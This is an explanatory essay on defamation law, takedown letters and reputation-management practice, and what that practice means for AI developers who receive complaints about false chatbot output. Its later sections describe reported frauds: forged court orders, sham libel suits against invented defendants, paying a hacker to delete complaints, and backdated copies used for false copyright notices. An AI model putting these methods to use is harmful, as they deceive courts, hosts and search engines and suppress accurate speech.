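# Takedown letters and defamatory AI output: what reputation management practice suggests for AI developers

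## Defamation, takedown letters and false statements by AI systems

Defamation is a false statement of fact about an identifiable person, communicated to someone else, that harms the person's reputation. Written defamation is called libel. Someone who finds a libel about themselves on a website can sue, but a cheaper first step is to send a takedown letter, which is a request or legal demand that whoever controls the statement remove or change it. Online reputation management firms, which work to improve what people find when they look up a client, have sent such letters for about two decades. They also sell other services, such as pushing unwelcome pages down the search results.

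Since 2023, the companies that build and run AI systems, here called developers, have been getting similar complaints because their systems sometimes make false statements about real people. Binns and Edwards (2024) describe an early case in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*. Alexander Hanff discovered that ChatGPT was telling people he was dead, and he asked its developer, OpenAI, to erase his data from the model.

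### What counts as defamation

American courts often start from four elements of defamation, which the Rhode Island Supreme Court quoted from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. The plaintiff must prove a false and defamatory statement about another person, an unprivileged communication of it to a third party (which lawyers call "publication"), fault amounting at least to negligence, and damage, though for some especially harmful accusations the plaintiff need not prove a specific loss. A communication is privileged when the law protects the speaker from a libel suit, as it does for testimony in court.

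The elements of defamation vary slightly from state to state. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) listed five for Delaware, including that a third party understood the statement's defamatory character. In that case, the filmmaker and activist Robert Starbuck alleges that Google's AI tools produced false accusations against him. Google does not contend that the accusations are true.

Each element of defamation excludes some false AI output. If a chatbot shows a false answer only to the person it describes, no third party has received it. A false story about "a dentist in Leeds" defames nobody unless readers can work out which dentist it describes. A wrong date of birth concerns an identifiable person but would rarely hurt their reputation. Binns and Edwards mention one European complaint against OpenAI over a wrong date of birth, which rested on data protection law rather than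 defamation.

In the United States, the degree of fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who is suing. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court held that public officials cannot recover damages for a false statement about their official conduct unless they prove "actual malice", which means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite its name, actual malice does not require spite. The Court extended the rule to public figures three years later.

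The rule for private people comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974). Elmer Gertz was a lawyer for the family of a youth killed by a Chicago policeman. A magazine falsely accused Gertz of arranging a "frame-up" of the officer and falsely implied that he had a criminal record. The managing editor had made no effort to check any of this. The appeals court still found no actual malice, because the editor knew nothing about Gertz beyond what was in the article, and failing to investigate is not reckless by itself. Recklessness requires that the publisher had a "high degree of awareness" that the statement was probably false.

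The Supreme Court accepted that reading of the test but held that the test did not apply to Gertz, a private figure. States may let a private person win on a lesser degree of fault, usually negligence (a failure to take reasonable care), as long as they require some fault. The Court treated public figures differently because they can usually get a reply heard and, more importantly in its view, because they have voluntarily exposed themselves to the risk of false attacks. A person can also be a public figure for one controversy only, so the category includes people who are not celebrities.

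The choice of test also affects the standard of proof and the damages available. A public figure needs clear and convincing evidence of actual malice. A private person who proves only negligence can recover compensation for actual injury, but not punitive damages or damages that a jury presumes. Under the actual malice test, a publisher who never looked into a story is at less legal risk from a public figure than one who looked and found reasons to doubt it. This is partly why a letter pointing out an error can matter legally even when the recipient ignores it.

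Binns and Edwards explain that English law, by contrast, does not require the claimant to prove intention, but since 2013 it has required serious harm to reputation.

### Four things people want removed

Someone who wants a statement removed may be objecting to any of four things, which the law treats very differently. A hypothetical restaurant owner, Maria Lind, could find all four by searching for her own name.

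- A statement shown to be false: a blogger writes that a court convicted Lind of tax fraud, and the court file shows that the defendant was another woman with the same name.
- An unverified claim, meaning one that nobody has yet shown to be true or false: an anonymous former waiter writes that Lind kept the staff's tips, and no payslips or other witnesses have turned up.
- A true but unwelcome fact: the local paper reported that inspectors closed her restaurant for a week because of mice, and they did.
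- An opinion: a diner writes that the food is dull and the prices are an insult.

Lind would probably like to see all of them disappear. She has a straightforward defamation claim only over the tax fraud story, and even there she has to prove fault. She has no claim over what was said about the mice, because it is true and truth is a complete defence.

The leading American case on opinion is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990). A newspaper columnist had implied that Michael Milkovich, a high school wrestling coach, lied under oath. Ohio judges had classed the column as protected opinion, partly because it ran on the sports page under the heading "TD Says". The Supreme Court refused to create a separate exemption for anything labelled "opinion". It considered whether the words implied a fact that someone could prove false, and decided that they did, without deciding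 whether Milkovich had lied. Writing "In my opinion Jones is a liar" can do as much damage as writing "Jones is a liar". But writing that in one's opinion a mayor shows "abysmal ignorance" by accepting the teachings of Marx and Lenin asserts nothing provably false. The law also protects obvious exaggeration. In an earlier case, the Court had held that readers of a local newspaper would not take the word "blackmail", applied to a property developer's hard bargaining, as an accusation of the crime. Lind's diner can therefore safely write "dull", but would be much less safe writing "I think she waters the wine".

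The unverified claim is the hardest of the four. In 1986 the U.S. Supreme Court held that a plaintiff who seeks damages from a media defendant over speech of public concern must prove the statement false. The Court acknowledged then, and again in *Milkovich*, that this rule protects some speech that is "false, but unprovably so". It accepted this because, if publishers had to prove truth, fear of liability would keep them from printing things that are true. The Court left open whether the rule covers defendants outside the media. Lind might therefore lose in court even if the waiter's story about the tips is a lie, because she cannot prove that it is.

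Anyone who receives a takedown letter is less able than a judge to sort these cases, because the letter usually gives one side's account, without witnesses or cross-examination. Its writer can call any of the four libellous. A case can also move from one category to another over time. The waiter's claim is unverified, but if the payslips surface, they will show whether it is true.

### Authors and hosts

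The blogger, the waiter, the reporter and the diner are authors. The review site and the blogging platform are hosts, because they carry statements that other people wrote. This distinction once mattered little in principle, because under a basic rule of English libel law, anyone who repeats a libel is as responsible as its original author. Hosts were also more attractive targets because, as Binns and Edwards point out, the author of an online libel may be abroad, hard to identify or without money, while a large platform is wealthy.

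In the early years of the commercial internet, legislators worried that full liability for everything users wrote would ruin platforms and lead them to delete lawful speech. A platform can't read every post before it appears, let alone check it. The United States and the European Union responded by protecting hosts from liability, though on quite different terms.

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 (47 USCS § 230) bars treating the provider or user of an online service as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". Courts have read this broadly, and for defamation the protection is close to complete. It continues after a complaint arrives. If Lind proves to a review site that a post about her is false, and the site leaves the post up, Section 230 still generally protects the site. She can sue the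 author, if she can find out who that is. But the protection covers only information provided by "another" provider, so a service remains responsible for information it developed itself.

In December 2025, the Office of Senator Dick Durbin (2025) announced a bill by Durbin and Senator Lindsey Graham that would repeal Section 230 two years after the bill's enactment. A repeal proposal with the same two-year delay was still pending in mid-2026, when the California State Assembly was considering a resolution urging Congress to adopt it.

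Under Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which carried over a rule from 2000, a host is not liable for illegal content its users store as long as it has no actual knowledge of that content. Once it knows, it must act "expeditiously" to remove the content or disable access to it. In claims for damages, awareness of facts that make the illegality apparent is enough to trigger this duty.

The Council of the European Union and the European Parliament explain in the Act's recitals that a letter can supply the knowledge only if it is precise and well substantiated enough for a diligent operator to identify the content, assess it and, where appropriate, act. Knowing generally that users sometimes post illegal things does not count. Under the recitals, hosts should also respect users' freedom of expression when they remove material, and the protection does not cover information that comes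 from the provider itself.

An American review site can ignore Lind's letter about the tips without legal risk from the post. A European site that ignores it could be held liable if a court later finds the claim illegal and the letter adequate. Deleting the post is therefore safer for the European site, even if the waiter was telling the truth.

### Language models, hallucination and retrieval

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next. Developers train it on enormous quantities of text, much of it from the web, by adjusting the numbers inside the model until its predictions improve. The model learns patterns from this text, and some of them amount to information about people. Binns and Edwards give the example that the phrase "2008 US Presidential Election winner" often comes just before the word "Obama". A model that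 has learned this pattern can answer a question about the election. The surrounding words also help a model distinguish two people who share a surname.

The same procedure can produce an equally fluent sentence about a person when the model has learned little or nothing about them. Output that presents something false or unsupported as fact is usually called "hallucination". Binns seems to have met an example himself. A website quoted him on whether an AI-generated actor could take over a role in the Harry Potter films. He had no memory of speaking to the site, and it placed him at Cambridge rather than Oxford, where he works. He and Edwards assume that a language model wrote the quotation, though they say they cannot prove it. The words themselves were harmless enough, but the apparent link with a clickbait site might hurt an academic, and readers had no sign that a machine might be involved.

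Many systems use retrieval, which means they fetch web pages or other documents and give the text to the model to use while it answers. Retrieval lets a system draw on material newer than its training and show where a claim came from, but it doesn't eliminate hallucination. Binns and Edwards cite tests in which commercial legal research tools that used retrieval still hallucinated fairly often.

Retrieval also means that a false accusation can reach a user in two ways. A system that finds the blog about Lind and repeats the story of her conviction has made a relayed statement, meaning one that repeats a claim from an identifiable source. The statement is fabricated if the system reports a conviction that no source supports. A link under the answer doesn't show which kind of statement it is, because a model can cite a real page for something the page does not contain.

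### When the system composes the words

The content removal business developed around sites that host other people's writing. A takedown letter to a review site concerns a fixed piece of text at a known address, which the site can delete without changing anything else. Much of this still holds when an AI system relays a statement from another source. If the blogger corrects the blog about Lind, a system that retrieves the page has accurate text to work from.

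A statement fabricated by an AI system has no source page behind it. Bloomberg Law's *When AI Prompts Are Evidence, Should Old Rules Apply?* (2025) contrasts voice assistants that fetch fixed answers with Meta's AI system, which composes original text, so that the result "feels authored, although no human wrote it". The developer resembles an author because its product generated the words, but it also resembles a host because none of its employees wrote or read them before they reached the user. The legal protections for hosts are designed for content that someone else supplied, and legal scholars such as Volokh and Bambauer argue that Section 230 does not cover what an AI system generates.

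The practical difficulty is at least as large. In a 2009 libel case about the short extracts that Google shows under its search results, an English judge observed that Google could not ensure the offending words never appeared again. It could only block particular web addresses. A developer facing a fabricated statement has a harder problem, because there is no address to block. The sentence in the complaint may survive only in one user's chat history, while the next person to ask about Lind gets the same accusation, a different one, or none.

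A developer that accepts a complaint therefore has to change how a system behaves, whereas a host would delete a post. Yet the letters they receive can look much the same, and some will concern unverified claims, opinions, or true statements. The central question is how far two decades of experience with hosts can guide a developer in answering these letters.

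## How takedown letters get material removed

Michael Fertik, a Harvard Law School graduate, launched ReputationDefender in October 2006. Gilbertson (2006), in *Delete Your Bad Web Rep*, reported that the firm charged $10 to $16 a month for reports on online material about a client, plus $30 for each item the client wanted removed. Bartow (2009), in *Internet Defamation as Profit Center*, quotes the firm's early advertising, which called the reporting service "SEARCH" and the removal service "DESTROY". Bartow points out that clients could target an item simply because they disliked it, even if it was neither inaccurate nor defamatory.

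### From a search to a legal demand

The work starts with a search for the client's name. ReputationDefender combined automated tools with human searchers and focused on social networks, blogs and photo-sharing sites. Once the client had picked out the unwelcome items, the firm had to find out who controlled each page. An author can withdraw a statement and a host can delete the page, but a search engine can only stop linking to it.

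Next, the firm sent a polite email that introduced itself, identified the client and the offending content, and asked the recipient to remove it, according to *Aiming for clean slate in cyberspace* (2007), a newspaper report on the new industry. The email made no threats. "Thereafter, we can get less polite," Fertik said, which could include complaining to the site's internet provider. If the owner still did not respond, the firm occasionally suggested hiring a lawyer. According to Stanford Law School's *That Stanford Thing*, the founders decided early on to refer clients to outside lawyers rather than do legal work themselves.

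Sometimes a request was enough to get material removed. A Wisconsin woman's former boyfriend had posted her phone numbers on Yahoo Answers, including in reply to someone who wanted the rapper 50 Cent's number, and strangers were calling her at three in the morning. She asked Yahoo to remove the posts, with little success, then paid ReputationDefender about $390, and the posts came down over three months. Yahoo told the newspaper that it removes contact details posted without permission, so the firm was asking for something Yahoo's own rules already provided, and nobody had to decide whether a statement was true.

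A host's rules can also help with defamation. ABA Journal's *Web Attacks Can Diminish Your Good Name, But Something Can Be Done* describes how a Florida law firm dealt with a disgruntled litigant's website attacking it. The firm wrote to the litigant, who refused to take anything down. It then identified the site's host, read its terms of service, and wrote to tell the host that the litigant's false statements violated them. The managing partner recalled that it may have taken more than one letter, but the material came down without a lawsuit. Section 230 would probably have protected the host if it had refused, but it was free to enforce its own terms.

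The next step up is a cease-and-desist letter, in which a lawyer demands that the recipient stop doing something and usually hints at a lawsuit. The Digital Media Law Project recorded one from September 2007. Lawyers for DirectBuy, which helps customers buy furniture directly from manufacturers, sent it to a man who ran three consumer complaint sites.

Copyright notices work faster than most libel complaints. Under American law, a host that wants protection from liability for its users' copyright infringements must remove material when the copyright holder asks, so hosts tend to comply automatically. Bartow identifies this as the "proprietary" technique ReputationDefender used to repeatedly get photographs of female law students removed from a site that was ranking their looks, though the students could have sent the notices themselves. Copyright notices don't help against a libel in someone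 else's words unless the sender fraudulently claims to own them, which the next section covers.

### What a sound letter contains

To check a complaint, a host needs enough information to find the statement and test it. The National Crime Victim Law Institute's *Sample Internet Take-Down Letter* (2021), addressed to Yahoo, opens with the name of the article, its web address and a request to remove or revise the stored copy that search engines draw on. In *The Legal Low-Down* (2014), the lawyer Carrie Goldberg tells people who want images taken down to record when each one appeared and how many views it has had, and to search for other copies before writing to anyone.

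For a libel complaint, the letter also has to deal with truth. Suppose Maria Lind, the hypothetical restaurant owner, writes to the platform that hosts the blog post about her supposed tax fraud conviction. A sound letter would contain:

- the address of the page, and of any copies she has found;
- the exact words she objects to, since the rest of the post may be accurate;
- the reason they are false, which is that the convicted woman has the same name but is somebody else;
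- evidence, such as the page of the court file that gives the defendant's date of birth, along with proof of Lind's own;
- the sender's authority, meaning a signed statement from Lind if a firm or a lawyer is writing for her;
- the remedy she wants, which might be deletion, a corrected sentence or a note at the top of the post.

Letter writers can easily neglect the choice of remedy. Lind could ask the host to add one line saying that the restaurant owner is a different person, which the host can do without giving up much. If she asks only for deletion, the host must either keep a false post or remove a true report of somebody else's conviction.

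A letter like this is also the most likely to count as notice under the EU's Digital Services Act. Many letters have contained much less.

### The letter to Consumerist

On 10 January 2007, ReputationDefender wrote to Consumerist, a consumer affairs blog, about an article in its archive. The article concerned a concert pianist who had phoned the travel company Priceline 215 times about a refund. Police arrested him for harassment, and he spent 40 hours in a cell before a judge dismissed the charges.

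The letter is long and friendly. In it, the firm explains that employers, universities and potential partners look people up online, and that everyone says things they later regret. It says the client finds the article "outdated and disturbing" and asks, "Would you be willing to remove or alter the content?" The letter includes the address, the client's name and the remedy. The firm does not claim that anything in the article is false, so the editor had nothing to check. Nearly identical paragraphs appeared a year later in a post to the Full Disclosure mailing list, which suggests that the firm was using a template.

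The blog replied "No" by email and published the whole letter in a new post, Consumerist's *... & ReputationDefender Can Eat A Dick*, whose title began with the pianist's full name. The post advised him to do something more newsworthy if he wanted the old story to sink in Google's rankings. Bartow observes that the blog's first post had mostly made fun of Priceline, whereas the new one attacked the pianist for attempting censorship. Two years later, the underlying newspaper story had become hard to find, but both blog posts still featured prominently in searches for his name.

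It wasn't the firm's only misfire. *Aiming for clean slate in cyberspace* reports that the blogger Jason Kuznicki, whom the firm had asked to remove a lawyer's name from a critical post, refused and wrote a second post mocking the request. The lawyer said she would never have authorised a letter to someone who had already criticised her, and Fertik apologised and returned her money. In Ireland, a statistics instructor who had accused a colleague of bullying published his correspondence with the firm, and another blog then spread it further. (Whether the accusation was true is a separate matter, which the report leaves open.)

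Fertik called such cases a "tiny percentage" of the firm's work and declined to say how often it succeeded. He also said the firm had stopped writing to irreverent blogs like Consumerist. This was sensible business, but it meant that whether a blogger got a letter depended partly on the blogger's temperament, not only on the post.

Lawyers' letters carry the same risk. *Removing Websites and Content from the Internet*, a law firm's guide, warns that some recipients scan the firm's letters and post them beside the original accusation as proof that the client wants to silence them. The firm suggests that a published letter may at least help show later that the author knew the statement was false. That is optimistic, because the letter proves only that the author knew somebody disputed the statement.

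Two months before the Consumerist letter, Fertik had told Gilbertson that the firm was "not too keen on the idea of squelching genuinely newsworthy speech". He conceded that articles in major publications and court records were extremely difficult and sometimes impossible to remove, and said clients got a full refund in those cases. The firm's policy is hard to distinguish from its practical limits, because it often could not have removed the speech it said it would respect. It evidently considered a blog's commentary on a newspaper story open to removal.

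### Why hosts comply when they don't have to

Gilbertson explains that a site owner who receives one of these letters does not have to remove anything until a judge orders it. Susan Crawford, then an associate professor at Cardozo Law School, still expected most recipients to comply "just to avoid the hassle of dealing with possible litigation". A recipient who felt threatened enough could go to court first and ask for a ruling that the post was lawful, but Crawford thought most people would "just buckle".

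Complying with a takedown demand can be reasonable even when the post is accurate. Suppose a blogger believes that refusing carries a 2% chance of a lawsuit, which would cost $50,000 to defend even if the blogger won. The expected cost of refusing is 0.02 × $50,000, or $1,000. An old post that earns a few dollars a year from advertising is not worth that much to its host. The $50,000 is hypothetical but within the range of real litigation costs. Scott Greenfield, a New York lawyer whom an online stalker had targeted, told the ABA Journal that suing such a person might cost $25,000 to $50,000, with no guarantee of success.

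The result depends on the numbers. Section 230 discourages lawsuits and ends many of them early, so an American host with good legal advice might put the risk at 0.1% and the cost at $10,000. The expected cost of refusing would then be $10, and the host might well keep the post up. A large platform also has to consider that giving in to one letter may encourage others. A blog like Consumerist may even gain from refusing, because it can write a new article about a pompous or pleading letter.

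The host can make this calculation without finding out whether the statement is true. Truth matters a little, since someone with a strong case is more likely to sue. But suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all complaints concern false statements, and that hosts remove 80% of the false statements and 60% of the true ones. Out of 100 complaints, hosts would remove 40 false statements and 30 true ones. About 57% of the removed statements would be false, compared with 50% of all those complained about. Removal is therefore very weak evidence that a statement was false.

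The ABA Journal describes a study by David Ardia, then at Harvard, of court decisions in which Section 230 came up. Courts dismissed more than three-quarters of the complaints, under Section 230 or on other grounds, and only 16% of plaintiffs established that the original source was liable. Yet in 55% of the cases, the material was no longer available from that source. Some defendants had removed it voluntarily or settled, and some sites had closed. Court orders accounted for only a small number of the removals. These disputes had all reached a court, so the 55% doesn't measure how often letters succeed, but it does show that statements often disappear without any finding that they were false.

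### Delisting and burying

If neither the author nor the host will remove a page, the next step is to ask the search engine to delist it. Delisting takes the page out of search results, but Goldberg notes that anyone with the exact address can still read it. *How to Remove Search Results Linking to False and Defamatory Content*, a guide by the law firm Vorys, recommends delisting for Ripoff Report, a complaints site that never deletes users' posts, even when a court order covers them. The client gets a court to declare the statements unlawful and then asks Google to drop the addresses from its results.

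Delisting a post from Google can leave its text in the search results. In *Libel Inc*, Bhalerao and McCoy studied nine sites that publish anonymous accusations about private people, mostly about infidelity. They found delisted posts whose text still appeared in Google because the same site repeated it on other pages, for example in a list of related posts. The headline usually contained the person's full name and a summary of the accusation, so the list alone could cause much of the damage. One reputation firm nonetheless charged 1,000 Canadian dollars plus tax to get a post removed only from Google.

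The last method is to leave the item up and publish enough favourable material to push it off the first page of results. DefendMyName, a competitor of ReputationDefender, charged from $1,000 a month for this in 2007. It advertised that it removed negative mentions from search results, but its founder said it tried to bury them under promotional sites, blogs and forum posts. A Google spokeswoman said adding positive content was allowed if the content was original and nobody used manipulative techniques to raise its ranking. ReputationDefender's version, MyEdge, started at $10,000.

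When a letter failed, reputation firms sometimes tried to bury the material instead. The Las Vegas Sun's *Code red* (2008) describes a financial planner who had lost an election in Nevada after bloggers mocked him and questioned his credentials. ReputationDefender asked the bloggers to stop, which made things worse, so it tried to bury their posts. By early 2008, a search for his name still brought up a few negative posts among flattering websites that someone had apparently created to bury them.

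Some of the favourable pages had little to do with the client. WBUR (2011) reported that ReputationDefender, by then renamed Reputation.com, had created a cooking blog for a woman who did not cook and whose customers had criticised her business. Fertik confirmed the story and said the firm had taken the blog down and made rules against producing such content again.

Unlike sending a takedown letter, burying material in search results needs nobody's agreement, so it leaves no letter for a recipient to publish. But it works equally well on libel and on accurate warnings. Bartow's main example is a person with a history of abuse who buries that history before meeting people through online dating. The effect may also be temporary. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Online image doctors* noted in 2007 that Google kept refining its search methods, so a fix that worked one day might not work the next.

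### How often any of this works

The firms' success rates are mostly unknown, and outside accounts disagree. Crawford expected most recipients to give in, but The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Scrub a dub Web* (2010) said that asking websites to remove items "seldom succeeds". Both could be right if they describe different kinds of letters, since Crawford was talking about recipients who fear a lawsuit.

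The success rate of ReputationDefender's best-known campaign is uncertain. After an 18-year-old woman died in a car crash in California in October 2006, photographs of her body leaked from the highway patrol and spread across the web. Her family hired the firm to get them removed. It is often said that about 300 of 400 sites complied, but reporting from the time supports the 300 better than the 400. The Las Vegas Sun reported that the firm had got the photographs off "hundreds of sites, although far from all of them". ABC News' *A Family's Nightmare* (2007) cites an investigator hired by the family who traced them to about 1,600 sites. If 300 sites complied out of 1,600, the success rate was about 19% instead of 75%.

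Even 75% would not have given the family what they wanted, because the photographs kept appearing on new sites. Newsweek's *One Family's Fight Against Grisly Web Photos* concluded in 2009 that neither the letters nor the attempts to lower the pages in search results had been very successful, and Fertik himself called it "a virtually unwinnable battle". The photographs were genuine and the family had no legal way to force websites to remove them, so the hundreds of owners who complied presumably did so out of decency or to avoid a dispute with a grieving family.

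In *Necessary, Unpleasant, and Disempowering* (2014), Google researcher Allison Woodruff looked at the problem from the side of people who want things removed. Woodruff first held short pilot interviews with seven ordinary internet users in the San Francisco Bay Area. For the main study, Woodruff interviewed 21 people across the United States by phone for an hour each, chosen because information online about themselves or their small businesses had bothered them. They included a writer, an attorney and a life coach.

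Most participants never solved their problem. Friends and relatives readily deleted embarrassing photographs, but participants expected little success in persuading hostile authors, and had little. Most were reluctant to post a rebuttal because they feared provoking another attack or did not want to dignify an unfair one. The damaging material usually broke none of the host's rules. Several people wrote repeatedly to websites or search engines and got no reply. One man felt that his only leverage over the author of a post was to offer $10,000 worth of his product for removing it.

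Many had also approached reputation firms. One participant, who ran a small tutoring business, had gone through about 25 of them and received a quote of $3,000 a month. Others found the firms "sketchy" or their methods vague, and some thought manipulating search results was unethical. None of the participants bought a service.

Woodruff also noticed that people found it about equally hard to get true and false information removed. The sample is so small that this is only a hint, but it fits the idea that a host's decision depends mostly on things other than truth. The sample may also underrepresent people whose problem vanished after one email, because Woodruff recruited people who had been bothered by something online. Nobody in the study had hired a firm, so the interviews can't show whether paying for help would have worked.

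Bhalerao and McCoy's data are larger but leave a similar gap. They asked six reputation firms what it would cost to remove one post from an accusation site. Five answered, with quotes of US$2,000 to US$5,800 and one of C$3,500. They also followed 2,312 posts on the nine sites for four weeks, and two of the posts disappeared. Removal from such sites is therefore rare, but the data don't show how often paid requests fail, because nobody knows how many of the people in the posts had asked for removal.

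### Changing what chatbots answer

The public relations trade has begun to adapt these methods to AI systems. *When AI Generates Your Crisis* (2026), a guide from the trade publication Everything-PR, recommends steps that would have been familiar in 2007. The client should first record the exact question and answer, the system's name and the date. The client should then use the developer's error-reporting form, which the guide considers often faster and more effective than going straight to lawyers. After that, the client should look for the source of the error, such as a poor Wikipedia entry, an outdated directory or a hostile blog post that the system retrieves, and get it fixed. Everything-PR also offers an index of the trade outlets that AI systems cite most on crisis communications, to show clients where coverage is likely to influence the answers.

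This last product is an adaptation of burying. A firm used to place favourable pages where Google would rank them highly, and now it tries to place them where a chatbot will retrieve them. This could plausibly work for statements that the chatbot relays from a source. Everything-PR advises that "models hallucinate based on inputs", but a fabricated statement has no source page to fix. Publishing accurate material about the person might still help by giving the system something better to retrieve.

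The guide also says that developers "usually accept correction requests with documentation" when a false statement is easy to check. It gives no figure for "usually", and firms that sell this kind of help benefit if clients believe the claim. A chatbot's answers vary, so one answer without the error after a firm intervenes proves little. A fair test would ask the system the same questions many times before and after the intervention. It would also include similar people who had hired nobody, because an error can disappear without a firm's help when developers update their models or the web changes.

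## Where the removal business draws ethical lines, and how they are crossed

A firm that charges for each page it removes earns nothing when an honest letter fails. Some firms accept the loss or push the page down in search results instead. Others have deceived hosts, search engines, courts and their own clients. When a host can't judge whether a statement is true, it looks for something easier to check, such as a court order or a copyright claim, and several of these firms' methods involve supplying a fake one.

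### Removers with ties to the complaint sites

For a 2021 article, the New York Times reporters Aaron Krolik and Kashmir Hill investigated who profits from sites that publish anonymous attacks. Krolik wrote a post calling himself a "loser who will do anything for attention", added an awkward selfie, and put versions of the post on five of these sites. He gave each selfie its own watermark so that they could tell which post any later copy came from.

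One copy turned up on another site within two hours. Within a month, 21 copies of the five posts had appeared on 15 sites, according to the article, which the NZ Herald also carried. Advertisements for removal services ran next to the copies. By those services' estimates, removing all 26 pages would have cost about $20,000, or roughly $770 each. The prices did not depend on whether a post was true. "Loser" is an opinion, so the post would probably not have been libellous even if a stranger had written it.

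Some people who sold removal also had a stake in publication. Cyrus Sullivan, who ran the site that made the first copy, also sold a $699.99 "gold package", for which he changed the offending pages' code so that search engines would ignore them. Another remover said she often paid an "administrative fee" to the operator of the complaint site. When the reporters asked whether this was extortion, she said she couldn't give a direct answer.

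A third service, RepZe, quoted Krolik $1,500 to remove one post within 24 hours. Former customers said RepZe had removed their posts quickly, then threatened to restore them unless they paid immediately. They said the posts came back months later anyway. Aaron Greenspan, a software developer who had been attacked on the complaint sites, posed as a customer and found the name of a web developer in India in the hidden data of RepZe's contract. The reporters then linked the web developer to several complaint sites through registration details, shared internet addresses and shared Google advertising accounts. He denied owning the sites and said he only provided services to them.

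A client who hires a remover partnered with an attack site thinks an outsider is fighting the site on their behalf. Smith, who runs a marketing agency that does reputation work, writes in *10 reasons not to pay reputation-attack sites for removals* that these partnerships began after some credit card companies refused to process payments for the attack sites, which then needed somebody else to collect the money. Smith believes that most removers are separate businesses with private price agreements rather than fronts for the sites. In either case, the client's money keeps the site running, and the same post can reappear on a sister site.

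Krolik eventually found a free remedy. At the end of 2019, Google began delisting pages from "sites with exploitative removal practices" (Hill, 2021). Krolik submitted all 26 links through a form and Google removed them, though images from the sites kept reappearing in his results. Few victims seemed to know about the form, partly because advertisements for removal services crowded the results when people searched for help. To apply this rule, Google needs to know only how a site makes money, which is much easier to establish than whether an anonymous post is true.

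### Court orders against people who don't exist

Google usually won't delist a page just because someone calls it libellous. It often will if a court has found the page libellous, even though an order against the author doesn't bind Google. This policy is sensible, but it also gave people a reason to fake court orders.

The crude way is to forge a court judgment. In 2016, someone sent Google a fake Miami judgment against a business reporter, and Google delisted her article. The case number belonged to a different lawsuit, and the company named in the judgment had never sued her. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, tells the story in *Someone Trying to Vanish My Article About People Trying to Vanish Articles*, on The Volokh Conspiracy. He thinks Google spots most forgeries by checking them against court records.

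A genuine order based on a fake lawsuit is much harder to spot than a forged one. A firm files a libel suit in its client's name against an invented defendant, along with a document in which the "defendant" admits the statement is false and agrees to an injunction. The judge, believing the two sides have settled, signs the order, sometimes within a week. The firm then sends Google the order, which matches the one in the court's files.

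In October 2016, Volokh and Paul Alan Levy, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Citizen, described about 25 suits with this profile in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Dozens of suspicious court cases, with missing defendants*. The plaintiffs had supposedly written their own court papers, yet the papers shared snippets of legal language. Fifteen of the suits gave an address for the defendant, but a private investigator could not find any of those defendants at the addresses given.

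The investigation began with an email from Yelp telling Matthew Chan, who lives in Georgia, that it was about to remove his negative review of a local dentist because of a court order against him. Nobody had sued him, and the order named a "Mathew Chan" of Baltimore, who apparently did not exist. The dentist told the court that he hadn't filed the suit, and his lawyer alleged that a company led by Richart Ruddie had forged the dentist's signature. Ruddie denied it.

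Another of the suits, in Rhode Island, aimed to delist a blog's criticism of debt relief companies. One of those companies had agreed to pay a Ruddie firm $6,000 a month for a "proprietary de-indexing program". The client's chief executive, the supposed plaintiff, said through his lawyer that somebody had forged his signature too. The federal court cancelled its order because of "fraud on the Court", and Ruddie agreed to pay $71,000 to settle the claim, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *More apparently fake-defendant libel lawsuits aimed at vanishing material from Google?*. The clients may well have been victims, but they had agreed to pay a lot for a method nobody had explained to them.

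Other schemes need a real person. In some suits, someone unconnected to a post apparently swore that they had written it and that it was false. In others, the plaintiff won an order over a reader's comment under a newspaper article, and the order then served as grounds for delisting the whole article. Volokh suspects that reputation firms planted some of the comments.

Volokh went through American libel orders that people had sent to Google between 2012 and mid-October 2016. About 700 seemed legitimate. The rest did not:

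| Apparent problem | Orders |
|---|---|
| Forged document (including some later ones) | over 90 |
| Defendant may not exist | over 30 |
| Real person falsely claimed to be the author | likely over 30 |
| No real attempt to find and notify the defendant | about 60 |
| Aimed at official documents or news articles the defendant didn't write | about 10 |

Roughly a fifth of the orders were therefore suspect. Volokh is more certain about the forgeries than about the other categories, and he thinks some of the 700 may involve frauds too subtle for him to notice. In most of these cases, no real opponent had a chance to answer. A court order's reliability depends on whether the dispute behind it was real, and a recipient can't tell that from the order.

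Volokh could make this count because Google passes many of the requests it receives to Lumen, a public archive at Harvard. He said in Harvard Law School's *Shedding light on fraudulent takedown notices* that he would have missed most of the cases without it. Lumen (2017) reported that the Texas attorney general had sued a California company that allegedly dealt in falsified court orders. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two past prosecutions for forged court orders in libel takedown cases* describes earlier convictions of individuals who forged orders for themselves, including the owner of some small record labels.

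### Paying a hacker

Ripoff Report made exceptions to its policy of never deleting posts. Hill reported that it took down 14 posts from a campaign of false accusations after a lawyer had emailed for a year. The site also sold an "arbitration" service, for up to $2,000, to remove substantially false statements. A business owner who wanted a quick deletion still had few honest options.

Between October 2016 and May 2017, Pierre Zarokian, who ran a reputation firm in California, paid Joshua Epifaniou, a hacker in Cyprus, $1,000 for each complaint he deleted from Ripoff Report's database. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fraudulent Lawsuits and Illegal Hacks to Silence Online Consumer Complaints* (2020) quotes a plea agreement in which Zarokian admitted charging his clients $1,000 to $5,000 per complaint. More than 100 complaints were deleted. The FBI had chat logs in which Zarokian sent Epifaniou links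 to the complaints.

The two men told clients that a court had ordered the removals, according to *Cypriot Hacker Sentenced to Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona). The lie was believable because court orders were by then a common way to get pages removed. Both men pleaded guilty. In 2021, a judge sentenced Epifaniou to a year and a day in prison on top of the nearly four years he had already spent in custody, though his crimes also included extorting several other websites.

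### False copyright notices

To file a false copyright notice, the sender copies the unwelcome article onto another website, backdates the copy, and tells the host or search engine that the original is stolen. This requires no help from a judge or hacker. Hosts tend to comply with copyright notices anyway, and in this case the host sees two identical texts, with the copy appearing to be older.

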